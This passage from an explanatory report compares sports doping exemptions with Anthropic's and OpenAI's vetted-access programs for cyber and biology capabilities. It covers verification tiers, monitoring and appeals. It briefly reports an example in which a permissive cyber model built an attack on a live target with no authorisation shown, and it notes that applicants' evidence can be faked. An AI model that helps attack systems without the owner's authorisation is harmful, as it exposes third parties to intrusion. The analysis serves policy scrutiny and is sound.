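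The survey also found that administrative hurdles had kept seven per cent of the athletes, or about 45 people, from applying, so application statistics do not include them. Some may have switched to a permitted drug, but others may have gone without treatment or taken the banned drug anyway. Vernec, Healy and Banon suggest in their BJSM summary that athletes may also avoid treatment they need because they fear being called cheats.

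### Why the counts can't measure abuse

Vernec said the 2024 study's results helped to dispel concerns that exemptions are prone to misuse, SwimSwam reported. If 0.9% of Olympians hold an exemption, at most 0.9% can be abusing one that is valid during the Games. But the count doesn't show how many of those 258 athletes were ill.

A high approval rate is no more informative. Let *f* be the share of applications that do not deserve approval, *a* the share of those that the committee approves anyway, and *g* the share of deserving applications that it approves. Then

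approval rate = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*g*

and

undeserved share of exemptions = *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*g*).

Organisations publish the approval rate, which depends on three unknowns: the share of applications that are deserving, how often the committee approves those, and how often it rejects the rest. Take two invented committees that each receive 100 applications and approve every deserving one. The first receives five bad applications and approves them all, so its approval rate is 100% and 5% of its exemptions are undeserved. The second receives 50 bad applications and rejects 40 of them, so its approval rate is 60% and one in six of its exemptions is undeserved. The second committee is far better at spotting bad applications, but a higher share of its exemptions are undeserved because it receives ten times as many of them. Similarly, if an AI company announced that it had approved 98% of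 applicants to a vetted-access program, outsiders could not tell from that figure how many of those approved deserved access.

With better data, researchers could estimate the unknowns separately. To estimate *a*, they could mix realistic invented files with real ones and count how many a committee approves. To estimate *g* roughly, they could have a second committee decide a random sample of deserving files without knowing the first result. They could also compare the dates of exemptions with race dates. If exemptions for a chronic illness cluster in the weeks before athletes' most important races, and the illness doesn't follow that pattern, something other than illness is probably driving the applications.

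Some researchers already link exemptions to drug tests. *Summer Olympic sports and female athletes* compares the banned substances detected by laboratories in France, Australia and New Zealand, with and without taking exemptions into account. In France, AFLD's board closed 25 disciplinary cases in 2025, 16 of them because the athlete had a valid exemption. Such figures show how often an exemption excuses a positive test, but not whether the athlete should have been given the exemption.

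The share of bad applications, *f*, is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what applicants know and won't admit. Randomised response, a survey method that protects people who confess, might help. Each athlete secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" if she rolls a six, and otherwise answers truthfully. Any individual "yes" could therefore be due to the die. But if 600 athletes take part, about 100 will say yes because of the die, so a total of 150 suggests that about 50 of the other 500, or 10%, did what the question describes.

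*Doping prevalence among Danish elite athletes* reports a survey of 771 athletes that used this technique to ask about doping in general. It estimated that between 3.1% and 26% had doped at some point in their lives, which is a wide range. In a survey about exemptions, 600 athletes would include only five or six exemption holders at the Olympic rate, so researchers would have to recruit holders directly, probably with help from the agencies that approved their exemptions.

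## Who checks the people who grant exemptions?

WADA can read the files behind the published counts, which can't show how many exemptions athletes didn't deserve. Several bodies check the work of TUE committees, mostly using WADA's records or powers.

| Check | What triggers it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in WADA's database | Every decision on an exemption | Nothing directly, but other bodies can then read the file |
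| WADA review of a grant | WADA's own choice, or a request | WADA can cancel the exemption |
| WADA review of a refusal | Usually a request from the athlete | WADA can grant the exemption |
| Appeal | A complaint from an athlete, national agency or federation | CAS or another appeal body can overturn the decision |
| Questionnaires and audits | WADA's schedule | An organisation's procedures and, in the end, its standing under the Code |
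| Independent observers | A major Games | The organisers' practice, through advice and a public report |

### A second reading of the file

Organisations must enter each decision in the database within 21 days. WADA requires the file of a granted exemption to come with a summary in English or French that clearly establishes the diagnosis, and it requires the reasons for any refusal. The athlete's national agency, her federation and the organiser of any event she wants to enter can also read the file of a granted exemption.

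WADA normally monitors whether organisations enter their exemptions on time. In 2022, however, its staff left this out of routine monitoring to prioritise a large questionnaire, according to WADA's *2022 Compliance Annual Report* (2023).

WADA can review almost any decision at any time. Its own committee of physicians applies the same four criteria afresh, and WADA must cancel an exemption that doesn't meet them. WADA must review a case if a federation refuses to recognise a national exemption and the athlete or her agency refers the refusal to WADA. It must also review a case if a national agency objects, within 21 days, to an exemption that a federation granted.

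Whoever asks for a review pays a fee. WADA can charge its costs to an organisation whose decision it reverses, which gives committees a reason to decide carefully. But in a compulsory review, WADA can also charge a national agency that objected and lost, which may discourage small agencies from challenging a federation.

An athlete can appeal to CAS against a federation's refusal, and to a national appeal body against a national agency's refusal. If WADA reverses a decision, the athlete, her national agency or the federation can appeal. The shooting federation did this and overturned WADA's ruling in favor of the Austrian shooter.

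All these routes work better against wrong refusals than against undeserved grants. A refused athlete knows about the decision and has good reason to challenge it. Berger's case and the Austrian shooter's both began with a refusal. An athlete with an undeserved exemption will keep quiet, and her rivals can't challenge a decision they have never heard of. If a national agency grants an exemption too easily, the decision will probably stand unless WADA chooses to review it.

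WADA's choice will matter even more from January 2027, when most federations lose the right to reassess national exemptions. They may not lose much, since the Paralympic committee rejected only one exemption in 2024, while approving 29 and recognising 92 that other bodies had granted (International Paralympic Committee, *2024 IPC Annual Anti-Doping Statistics*, 2025). But the 92 include exemptions it recognised automatically, so the figures don't show how many of them its physicians reviewed. National committees may also take more care when they expect a second committee to read their files.

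Published figures on how often WADA reverses exemption decisions are hard to find. The operational targets in WADA's 2022 compliance report cover audits, questionnaires and rule reviews, but not reviews of individual exemptions.

Without knowing how many exemptions WADA has reversed, outsiders can't tell a system with few bad exemptions from one in which nobody looks for them. They would also need to know how many files WADA had reviewed and how it had picked them. Suppose it reread 300 granted exemptions, chosen at random, and reversed none. If 1% of all exemptions were bad, a random sample of 300 would include none of them only about 5% of the time, so the true share would probably be below 1%. If WADA had picked the 300 because of complaints, outsiders would learn little about the rest. Even with a random sample, reviewers could fail to spot a good forgery.

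### Audits and observers

WADA also examines how organisations run their exemption programmes. Its questionnaire has about 240 questions for national agencies and 210 for federations. It audits a smaller number of organisations directly, and carried out 75 audits between December 2016 and the end of 2022.

Basic safeguards seem to have improved. In 2014, a French newspaper alleged a fault with the TUE committee at the UCI. In the 2017 questionnaire, WADA found faults of this kind at 25% of organisations. By 2022, the share had fallen to 2% in WADA's top priority tier and 10% in the second. Faults in the exemption process rose from 21% to 32% and 25% in the two tiers, but WADA attributes this to a more detailed review.

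WADA audited 44 organisations between the two questionnaires, and 33 of them (75%) had fewer faults of all kinds in the second. WADA takes this as a sign that audits work. Its totals imply that 38 of the 67 organisations it did not audit (57%) also improved. The difference is only weak evidence for audits, because WADA may have picked organisations that had more to correct.

An organisation that leaves serious faults uncorrected can lose its standing under the Code, but it gets several chances first. In September 2025 WADA put Côte d'Ivoire's agency on a watchlist and gave it four months to correct faults that the questionnaire had revealed (WADA, 2025). The agency missed the deadline, so WADA sent it a formal notice of non-compliance on 12 January 2026. The agency corrected the faults within the 21 days allowed, and WADA withdrew the notice (Athletics Africa, *WADA withdraws notice of non-compliance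 sent to Côte d'Ivoire NADO*, 2026).

Pressure of this kind can make an agency appoint a proper committee, but it doesn't cancel any particular exemption.

WADA sends a team of independent observers to major Games. In Paris in 2024 they reviewed the whole anti-doping programme, advised the organisers during the Games and published a report afterwards, according to WADA. Exemptions can be a weak point for event organisers. In 2022 WADA found an average of 3.3 exemption faults per organiser across three organisers, more than in any other area except testing. This was mainly because they had not updated their process and application form since their previous event. Observers can notice such faults in time to help, but only WADA and the appeal bodies can overturn an exemption.

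Some of the organisations that WADA checks also help to govern it. According to its guidelines for board members, governments and the Olympic movement fund WADA equally and each fill 20 of the 42 seats on its board (WADA, 2026). Federations hold four of the Olympic seats, and national agencies hold two of the government seats. Neither side has a majority, and physicians assess the medical criteria when WADA reviews an exemption. Still, the overlap gives outsiders a fair reason to ask for figures.

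### Why the files are secret

Outsiders can't check exemptions themselves because an exemption file is a medical record. Committee members, outside experts and staff must sign confidentiality agreements, and WADA keeps even the names of the doctors involved confidential. Without confidentiality, an athlete with an embarrassing illness might go untreated or take the drug in secret. But an outsider would need the doctor's name, the drug and the date to notice that one team doctor keeps requesting the same powerful drug before big races.

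Even a count of exemptions can expose an athlete. UKAD (2025) answered a freedom-of-information request by ranking the sports with the most approved applications from 2019 to 2024. Football came first, rugby union second, and cricket and rugby league tied for third. UKAD refused to give yearly rankings. A small sport might have appeared in one of them, and readers might then have identified an applicant or wrongly suspected an athlete who had never applied, which could harm that athlete.

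The 2027 standard allows some internal scrutiny. Until now, organisations could use application data only to decide applications and to pursue possible doping offences. From January they may also use it to evaluate the exemption programme, for instance by looking for trends. An agency could search its files for doctors whose patients receive unusually many exemptions, without publishing any names.

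### The Fancy Bears leak

On 18 July 2016, an investigator appointed by WADA reported that the Russian state had subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA recommended that the IOC refuse every athlete entered by Russia's Olympic committee for the Rio Games. The IOC left the decision largely to individual federations, and 111 Russians missed the Olympics. In September, hackers began publishing named athletes' exemption files.

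American prosecutors later charged seven officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with a hacking campaign that included the theft. The indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, in the U.S. District Court, Western District of Pennsylvania, describes the operation. The hackers began scanning WADA's network on the day of the Sochi report. In early August they emailed eleven WADA employees, posing as the agency's chief technology officer, and about four clicked on a link that stole their passwords. GRU officers also travelled to Rio to break into Wi-Fi networks used by anti-doping officials.

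On 19 August an IOC anti-doping official logged in to WADA's database from Brazil, and the hackers captured the password. They also got into a second account that the official held for the Games, and they copied large amounts of data on 29 August and 6 September. They did not reach the wider database, but the two accounts gave access to exemption records because the organisers of a Games need to check which competitors have exemptions.

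The first records appeared on 12 September on the website of a group calling itself the Fancy Bears' Hack Team. They belonged to the gymnast Simone Biles, the tennis players Venus and Serena Williams and the basketball player Elena Delle Donne, all Americans, according to DW's *WADA slams Russia over hack attack* (2016). The next day WADA (2016) confirmed the breach and blamed a Russian espionage group called Fancy Bear. A second batch covered 25 athletes: ten Americans, five Germans, five Britons and one each from five other countries, including Russia, the Sports Integrity Initiative reported. The leaks that year also exposed Wiggins and Froome, according to NBC Sports.

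The hackers released records of nearly 250 athletes from almost 30 countries. They also broke into other sports bodies, and in August 2017 they published lists of footballers who had received exemptions before the 2010 World Cup. According to the indictment, the campaign was retaliation for the exposure of Russian doping. An indictment is only an accusation, but this one matches WADA's original attribution. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the group described itself as activists who wanted to show "how Olympic medals are won".

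Outsiders could now see details that officials had kept private when they checked exemptions. One record listed an athlete's daily dose, how the athlete took the drug and which physician had approved it. People could compare the dates of Wiggins's exemptions with his racing calendar, and MPs later investigated the questions this raised.

The leak was a poor guide to exemptions in general, because the hackers chose what to release and started with Americans. They promoted the material to reporters, messaging about 116 on Twitter and exchanging emails with about 70. In the emails, they asked reporters only to name the group in their articles and send back a link. Some of the documents were also inaccurate. In October 2016 WADA announced that not all the published data matched its database, according to SecurityWeek, and it asked the people affected to report errors, according to Reuters' *Doping*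 (2016).

Much of the harm fell on athletes who had followed the rules. The website named them and listed diagnoses such as attention deficit disorder, "drug addiction" and "circulatory collapse". SecurityWeek reported that the hackers called those listed "doping addicts". The IOC confirmed that the athletes in the first release had not broken anti-doping rules in Rio, but their records were already public. Venus Williams said she was disappointed by what had happened to her medical data, according to Sky Sports. An athlete who wanted to clear her name would have had to reveal even more about her illness. WADA held that athletes should not have to defend a legitimate exemption in public, according to Cycling Weekly's *WADA explains how Fancy Bears hackers got into athletes' confidential medical files*.

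WADA closed every database account created for Rio, disabled self-service password resets and increased its monitoring, according to a statement that Infobae (2021) reproduces. Such measures make theft harder, but each additional reviewer with access to a file adds a password that a thief can steal. An AI company that asks applicants to prove a need would have the same problem. It might have to store information worth stealing, such as unpublished research plans or details of unfixed software flaws.

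### Counts without names

Baseball and the ITA have both tried to inform the public without identifying athletes. In baseball, an independent administrator publishes a yearly report with the number of exemptions for ADHD and for other conditions, and the number of players disciplined over each type of drug. The ITA's public dashboard, which it plans to update every year, shows applications by year, outcome, sport and class of substance. It leaves out the applicant's name, medical condition and country, as Triathlon Magazine points out. Toby Cunliffe-Steel, a former New Zealand rower who sits on WADA's Athlete Council, welcomed the dashboard because information that is hard to find can lead to "confusion or suspicion".

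Baseball's figures are better than the ITA's for spotting a problem, because they give the main diagnosis and anyone can turn them into a rate and track it from year to year. The ITA covers many more sports, but it reports categories such as stimulants, which don't reveal the illness. Its caution is reasonable, because a diagnosis in a sport with two or three applicants could easily identify one of them, whereas an ADHD exemption in baseball could belong to any of about 1,200 players.

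Both also report on their own work. The ITA's committee decides the applications that appear on the ITA's dashboard, and baseball's administrator helps approve the exemptions he counts. Neither publishes an outside opinion on whether the approvals were right.

The French anti-doping agency approved 72% of retroactive applications in 2025, up from 60% in 2024 (AFLD, 2026). It would be useful for other agencies to publish the same figure. Retroactive applicants may already know their test results, so if the approval rate kept rising, outsiders could ask whether more of the cases were real emergencies or the committee had become more lenient.

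Yearly totals can reveal a sudden change, such as the 2007 jump in baseball's ADHD exemptions, but not a single doubtful exemption. Wiggins's exemptions for triamcinolone would have added only one to the glucocorticoid count in each of three years, which no reader would have noticed.

### How the known cases came to light

Journalists, hackers and politicians brought most of the known cases to public attention. A newspaper questioned the handling of Froome's exemption, and hackers exposed Wiggins's. ESPN reported on testosterone in mixed martial arts, and Congress obtained baseball's figures. Armstrong's backdated prescription is a partial exception, because USADA, a national agency, published the sworn testimony about it thirteen years after the race. None of the five cases came to light through a WADA review, an audit or an observer at a Games.

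These cases are weaker evidence against WADA's checks than they seem. Baseball and the state athletic commissions ran their own exemption systems, and Armstrong produced his certificate before the World Anti-Doping Code existed. Only the Froome and Wiggins cases tested WADA's checks, and in Froome's case WADA accepted the UCI's handling. Failures are also more visible than successes, because newspapers report the doubtful exemptions they find, while WADA can cancel an exemption without the public learning of it. WADA may have stopped other abuses this way, but outsiders cannot tell without a count of its reviews and reversals.

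Official bodies have been better at acting on patterns in their own records. Such patterns led first the IOC and later WADA to change the rules on asthma inhalers.

Official investigators were also useful once someone else had raised a case. The leak revealed which drug Wiggins had taken and when, but MPs had to ask specialists whether it was a sensible treatment for his asthma. WADA could have asked them in 2011, when he received his first exemption for triamcinolone. Rules attached to a UNESCO convention in 2010 already allowed WADA to reverse exemptions, and it could have consulted the specialists without making any athlete's file public.

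## How do AI companies decide who may use restricted capabilities?

Anthropic and OpenAI each write the rules for their own vetted-access programs, decide who qualifies and can withdraw access later, although the US government takes part in some of Anthropic's decisions. In sport, by contrast, separate bodies grant, review and overturn exemptions.

Anthropic at first shared its Mythos models only with vetted partners, through Project Glasswing. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. The company said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the models' cyber capabilities. It planned to admit more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

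A second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's weaker models for security professionals who applied. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the program would also cover Mythos models. By October 2026, Anthropic had added them and divided the program into three access tiers.

### Three tiers for cybersecurity

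According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone can use the ordinary models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, so most programmers never need to apply. The program is for people whose legitimate work Claude blocks. Much of that work is penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find out how a criminal could get in. A red team is a group that does this regularly, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

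| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
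| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The tier depends more on the work an institution does than on its importance. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. Anthropic expects most such companies to use Defense Access because they mainly protect their systems.

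To get Defense Access, an applicant must prove her identity, describe her security work and accept the terms. She or her organisation also needs basic login protections, a requirement Anthropic will tighten on 15 December 2026. Anthropic doesn't require outside evidence that her description of her work is true, and its two-day review target leaves little time to look for any. This resembles the abbreviated exemption that WADA once gave asthmatic athletes on a doctor's note, except that Anthropic reviews the application before access begins. On a Team plan, access covers every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work.

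Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. In an email to a customer, Anthropic (2026) added that it blocks ransomware development whatever the user's status. These bans apply regardless of need, as does Nevada's refusal to consider testosterone exemptions. A company that wanted to test its own website against a denial-of-service attack would apparently have to do so without Claude's help.

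Another rule forbids any request with "stated malicious intent". This will catch careless attackers, but a competent one will not state it.

Anthropic also shares some of Mythos's ability without giving people the model itself. Customers on its Enterprise plan can have Mythos scan their code through Claude Security, which suggests patches for a person to review. Anthropic limits the form of access, much as sport limits the dose of asthma inhalers, so people who only need a scan don't have to prove anything about themselves.

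### A small firm applies

A hospital hires a hypothetical penetration-testing firm, three years old and with five testers, to attack its online booking system and report the results. Fable can search the hospital's code for flaws, but in September 2026 Anthropic listed penetration testing and writing exploits among the tasks it redirects from Fable to its Opus models. Opus may also block these tasks, so the firm applies for Red Team Access.

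An administrator has to apply from the account in which the firm will use Claude. Anthropic treats a firm's ordinary Claude account and its account on Claude Console, the service for developers, as separate organisations, so approval for one doesn't cover the other. This tier requires either a Console account or an Enterprise plan.

The firm's director then proves his identity with a passport or other government photo ID. Anthropic asks for the physical document, not a photocopy, and may ask him to take a live selfie. He also supplies the firm's legal name, address and registration number.

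Next, he attests that the firm has six security controls, including background checks on staff, company-controlled devices, restrictions on outgoing network traffic and phishing-resistant logins. Several of these guard against account theft, since a criminal who took over a tester's account would also gain the tester's permissions. At this stage, Anthropic accepts the firm's word that the controls are in place.

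The last requirement is evidence about the firm's work, and a well-established testing firm needs only one item in its own name. This could be accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of security response teams), a recent credit in the CVE list (the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) for reporting a flaw, or authorisation to add flaws to that list.

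The invented firm has none of these, so it must provide everything on a longer list:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed

Anthropic reviews applications faster if it can check the evidence independently, for example in a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. One accreditation can replace four other items because an outside body has already examined the firm, and a reviewer can confirm that in minutes. Accepting those four items instead at least gives an honest small firm a way to qualify without accreditation.

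The director can't edit or withdraw the application after submitting it. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, Anthropic grants that while it considers the rest of the application, so the testers can at least analyse malware and confirm known flaws in the meantime.

### Approval for the firm's clients

If Anthropic approves the firm after two weeks, the testers still can't use their new access on the hospital's booking system. The hospital is a client, and approval covers only "internal use", meaning work on the firm's own code, products and infrastructure. Independent bug-bounty research, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws, also counts as internal use.

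The firm therefore applies again, this time to offer a "managed service". In the application, it describes how the service runs, who operates Claude and what clients receive, and names a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. The hospital may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and may not give Claude instructions or see the raw output. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

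If Anthropic meets both targets, the firm will have waited about 21 days, which is also how long a TUE committee has to decide on a complete application. But Anthropic warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. It also describes no emergency route like the retroactive exemption in sport, so a firm without any access could not use the restricted tools during an attack on the hospital and justify it afterwards.

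After approval, an administrator still has to create or choose a separate workspace in Claude Console, add the testers and turn on the tier. The administrator can add only people on the team named in the application, and every administrator of the account takes one of the 75 places. If the firm exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

If Claude still blocks a permitted task, an approved firm can report the false positive through a form, and Anthropic says its team will review the block. This process doesn't help a firm whose application was rejected.

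A rejected firm can keep any lower tier it received and apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic doesn't promise to explain the refusal, so the firm may have to guess what was missing.

### What the firm has proved

The firm has shown that it exists, employs trained testers and has done this kind of work in the past year, but it hasn't shown that the hospital's test requires Mythos. A TUE committee examines one patient's need for one drug, while Anthropic examines whether an organisation belongs to a profession that regularly needs a set of capabilities.

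A testing firm may take on a new client every week, so requiring a separate application for each job would make the program almost useless to it. A diabetic athlete's need, by contrast, changes little from one year to the next.

A real testing firm could still use its access on a system whose owner never agreed to a test. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Its evidence lists for testing firms omit this confirmation, although the tier covers only authorised testing. This is odd, because a firm that tests other people's systems has more opportunity to exceed its permission than a team that tests its employer's.

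The firm's recent work sample is the closest thing in its file to a medical record, but it is fairly easy to fake. If the firm blacks out the client's name, Anthropic can't ask the client whether the job took place, and a dishonest applicant could make up the whole report. Certificates are stronger evidence because the issuer can confirm them.

Specialized Access comes much closer to a TUE. The applicant must show that it has authority to test the critical systems in question, and must describe the activities it can't carry out with Red Team Access. The second requirement is almost the same as the anti-doping criterion that no reasonable permitted alternative exists, but the alternative here is a less permissive setting rather than another medicine, so Anthropic can easily check whether it would block the work.

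### The government's part

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", which it says is why decisions take longer. Its program page doesn't specify which agency is involved, what information the government receives or whether it can veto an applicant.

The US government already had considerable influence over who could use Anthropic's models. Earlier in 2026, Mythos 5 was unavailable while it was under US export controls, and Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations only after the government approved. The controls also affected Fable 5. *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reported that Anthropic was preparing to restore worldwide access to that model after the government lifted them. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it again started with American organisations and coordinated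 with the government on giving access to others in the US and abroad.

A government can provide information that an AI company can't get from an applicant's registration number and website. It may know that an apparently ordinary firm works for a hostile intelligence service, or be able to confirm that a contractor has permission to test a power station.

Foreign applicants have reason to hesitate to apply. A European grid operator might have to explain which of its own systems it wanted to attack, and Anthropic might share that explanation with another country's government. If Anthropic refused the application, the operator couldn't tell whether the refusal was due to the operator's security controls or American foreign policy. In sport, by contrast, an athlete who suspects her national agency of bias can ask a different body to review the decision.

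### Anthropic's program for biologists

Anthropic also worked in partnership with the government to develop its Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets life scientists use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by late August 2026, and by late November it was inviting researchers to apply for the advanced capabilities of Mythos 5.2.

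Anthropic has told biologists much less than it has told security testers about how it decides who gets access. Its announcements say that biologists may apply, but not what evidence they must provide, how long a decision should take or what role the government plays. They also don't say whether a university post, an approved project or a certified laboratory would help an application.

An AI company can verify a user's profession without lifting any restrictions. Anthropic, for example, offers free and discounted subscriptions to scientists after verifying that they are principal investigators (heads of research groups) or equivalent at academic or nonprofit institutions. A biologist who qualifies still can't use Fable for professional biology, because her subscription has the same safeguards as before.

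Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't extend to biology. The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards, and the life sciences program leaves all safeguards outside its own field in place. Similarly, a TUE that lets an athlete with ADHD take a stimulant doesn't let her take testosterone.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks.

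OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example, from before the company introduced these tiers, of how a user's level of access can change the model's response. A user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner to find affected software. For a user with trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable program to test it on.

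The user then asked to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 declined, even with trusted access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, built the attack for the live target and tried it on a local copy. The printed request didn't show that the user had permission to attack that address. OpenAI may have checked this elsewhere, but in the example the extra help depended on the user's level of access, not on evidence about the target.

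OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty in the same announcement. To widen access, it wanted more confidence about who was using a model, which systems they were targeting and whether they had authorisation.

The gap between the tiers became large in August 2026, when OpenAI introduced Blue and Red. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Blue, completed 1.5% of the complex hacking requests in an OpenAI test, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, the new model for Red, completed 95%. The difference probably reflects willingness as well as skill, because OpenAI trained the Cyber model both to find and test vulnerabilities and to refuse fewer dual-use requests. The cause matters little when deciding whom to admit to Red, because either way admission gives users help they would almost never get from Blue.

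An individual can apply only for Blue. She must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove her identity and register a physical security key, a small device she needs to sign in. She must also turn on account protections that disable sign-in by password or text-message code. These steps make her account hard to steal, but OpenAI warns that they don't guarantee approval.

OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It may ask an organisation which defensive work it wants to support and what cybersecurity capabilities it has. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't publish a list of documents it would accept, so the hypothetical testing firm would find it harder to judge its chances before applying.

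The firm would have to apply for Red as an organisation. OpenAI permits tests on other people's systems with the owners' explicit authorisation, but it restricts Daybreak to internal use and forbids giving customers access. The firm's own testers could probably use it on the hospital's booking system, as long as the hospital didn't use the model. The rules could be clearer, since they also exclude "customer-facing workflows", so a careful director would ask before signing a contract.

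Approval for one tier doesn't unlock every model. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but Astra still treats them like ordinary users. OpenAI is working to change this. Even Red organisations need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Daybreak is also off by default, and users or administrators have to turn it on for work that requires it. This limits the damage if someone misuses an approved account.

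### OpenAI's routes for biology

OpenAI has several programs for life scientists, and they test need in different ways. The broadest covers its mainline models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* states that the company's checks help separate well-run organizations that use biology from people "without a legitimate scientific need".

An applicant must prove her identity, her affiliation and her authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and must have a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The organisation may then use the program only for the activities in its approved application, and must tell OpenAI if the information changes significantly.

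If a university's application described only the wheat biologist's project, she would breach the contract by asking for help with human viruses. Someone would still have to notice the breach, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the terms how it compares a user's requests with the approved purpose.

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's specialised model for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Request access* asks whether the applicant's research has a clear public benefit, whether the organisation has good safety oversight and whether it tightly controls access. Under the last criterion, the organisation should admit only people with a "defined, approved need". OpenAI apparently leaves that decision to the institution, which knows its scientists better than an AI company does. A university biosafety officer, for example, can quickly find out who works on which virus. But the officer's employer benefits when its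 scientists get the best tools, just as a team doctor's employer benefits when an athlete gets an exemption.

By December 2026 OpenAI had widened access to the model for eligible organisations, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind*. Organisations that want to build it into their own software still need approval.

Rosalind Biodefense, which gives free use of GPT-Rosalind to teams working on defences against disease, requires the fullest account of need. In *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI asks applicants to describe the problem, the planned work and what success would look like, and to explain why AI would be meaningfully useful. They must also explain how their team will work responsibly and share its results.

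OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations as early participants. Fourth Eon builds systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, to stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous organism. The Coalition wants to speed up vaccine development. Qualified teams worldwide can apply to the sponsorship program. OpenAI gives separate access to selected public health and biodefence partners in the US government and among its allies.

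Rosalind Biodefense is closer to a research grant than to an exemption, because OpenAI chooses the projects it considers most valuable. A TUE committee grants an exemption to every athlete who meets the four criteria, without ranking them or requiring them to show a public benefit. A scientist with a modest but legitimate project might qualify for access under TUE-style rules but lose to a more impressive proposal under OpenAI's approach.

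Selection makes sense when OpenAI is paying for the computing, or when it wants to start with few users and watch what happens, but it is harder to justify as a permanent way of deciding who may get an answer about virology. For the Life Science Research Special Access Program, institutions request an application through their OpenAI account representative, so a researcher at an institution without a service agreement can't apply.

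### Monitoring, expiry and refusal

AI companies can monitor approved users much more closely than drug testers can monitor athletes with exemptions, from whom they see only occasional samples. Anthropic requires participants in its cyber program to let it retain their data, and the default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags.

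Some large customers are exempt from data retention and can stay exempt for their internal cyber work. Anthropic would presumably have much less to examine if one of them misused the model. The company plans to replace these arrangements with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which the data stay in the customer's own storage while automated monitoring continues. By default, the customer will carry out any human review. This protects trade secrets, but an employee who reviews a colleague's suspicious requests may be reluctant to report them.

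CyberScoop reported that OpenAI also monitors Red organisations closely. In its trusted access program for biology, OpenAI requires customers to share the monitoring. It asks each customer to confirm that a named person is responsible for insider threats and for overseeing access, and the customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

Neither company publishes an expiry date for any of these permissions. Anthropic makes Defense users replace their API keys, the passwords that connect software to its models, at least every seven days, but sets no date by which an organisation must prove again that it does security work. An organisation's testers may leave or its business may change. Monitoring may catch a dangerous request after that, but only renewal would require the organisation to show that it still has its original reason for access.

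Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw cyber access at any time in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic alone decides whether an organisation has broken a rule. OpenAI's biology terms are broader, letting the company suspend or end access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary to protect its services or business.

None of the programs has published a right of appeal for refused applicants. Rosalind Biodefense accepts revised proposals but doesn't give detailed feedback on rejected ones. Reapplying is quicker and cheaper than a hearing at CAS, and may be enough for a firm that forgot to attach a certificate. It is little use to an applicant who believes the company misunderstood good evidence, because the same company will review it again.

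In the table, "not stated" means that the company's program page, form or announcement gives no rule.

| Program | Who decides | Proof of identity | Proof of need | Weaker tool first? | Expiry | Monitoring | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cyber: Defense | Anthropic | Photo ID; business details for organisations | Applicant's description of the work | Not stated | Not stated | Data retention and review of flags, with some exemptions | Reapply after seven days; appeal not stated |
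| Anthropic cyber: Red Team | Anthropic | Photo ID and business details | Evidence of professional testing | Not stated | Not stated | As for Defense | As for Defense |
| Anthropic cyber: Specialized | Anthropic, with the US government | Photo ID and business details | Authority to test critical systems | Must show what Red Team Access can't do | Not stated | As for Defense | As for Defense |
| Anthropic life sciences | Anthropic; government's role in decisions not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 30-day data retention by default | Not stated |
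| Daybreak Blue | OpenAI | Identity check and hardware key for individuals | Intended defensive use | Not stated | Not stated | Approval doesn't remove data retention | Appeal not stated |
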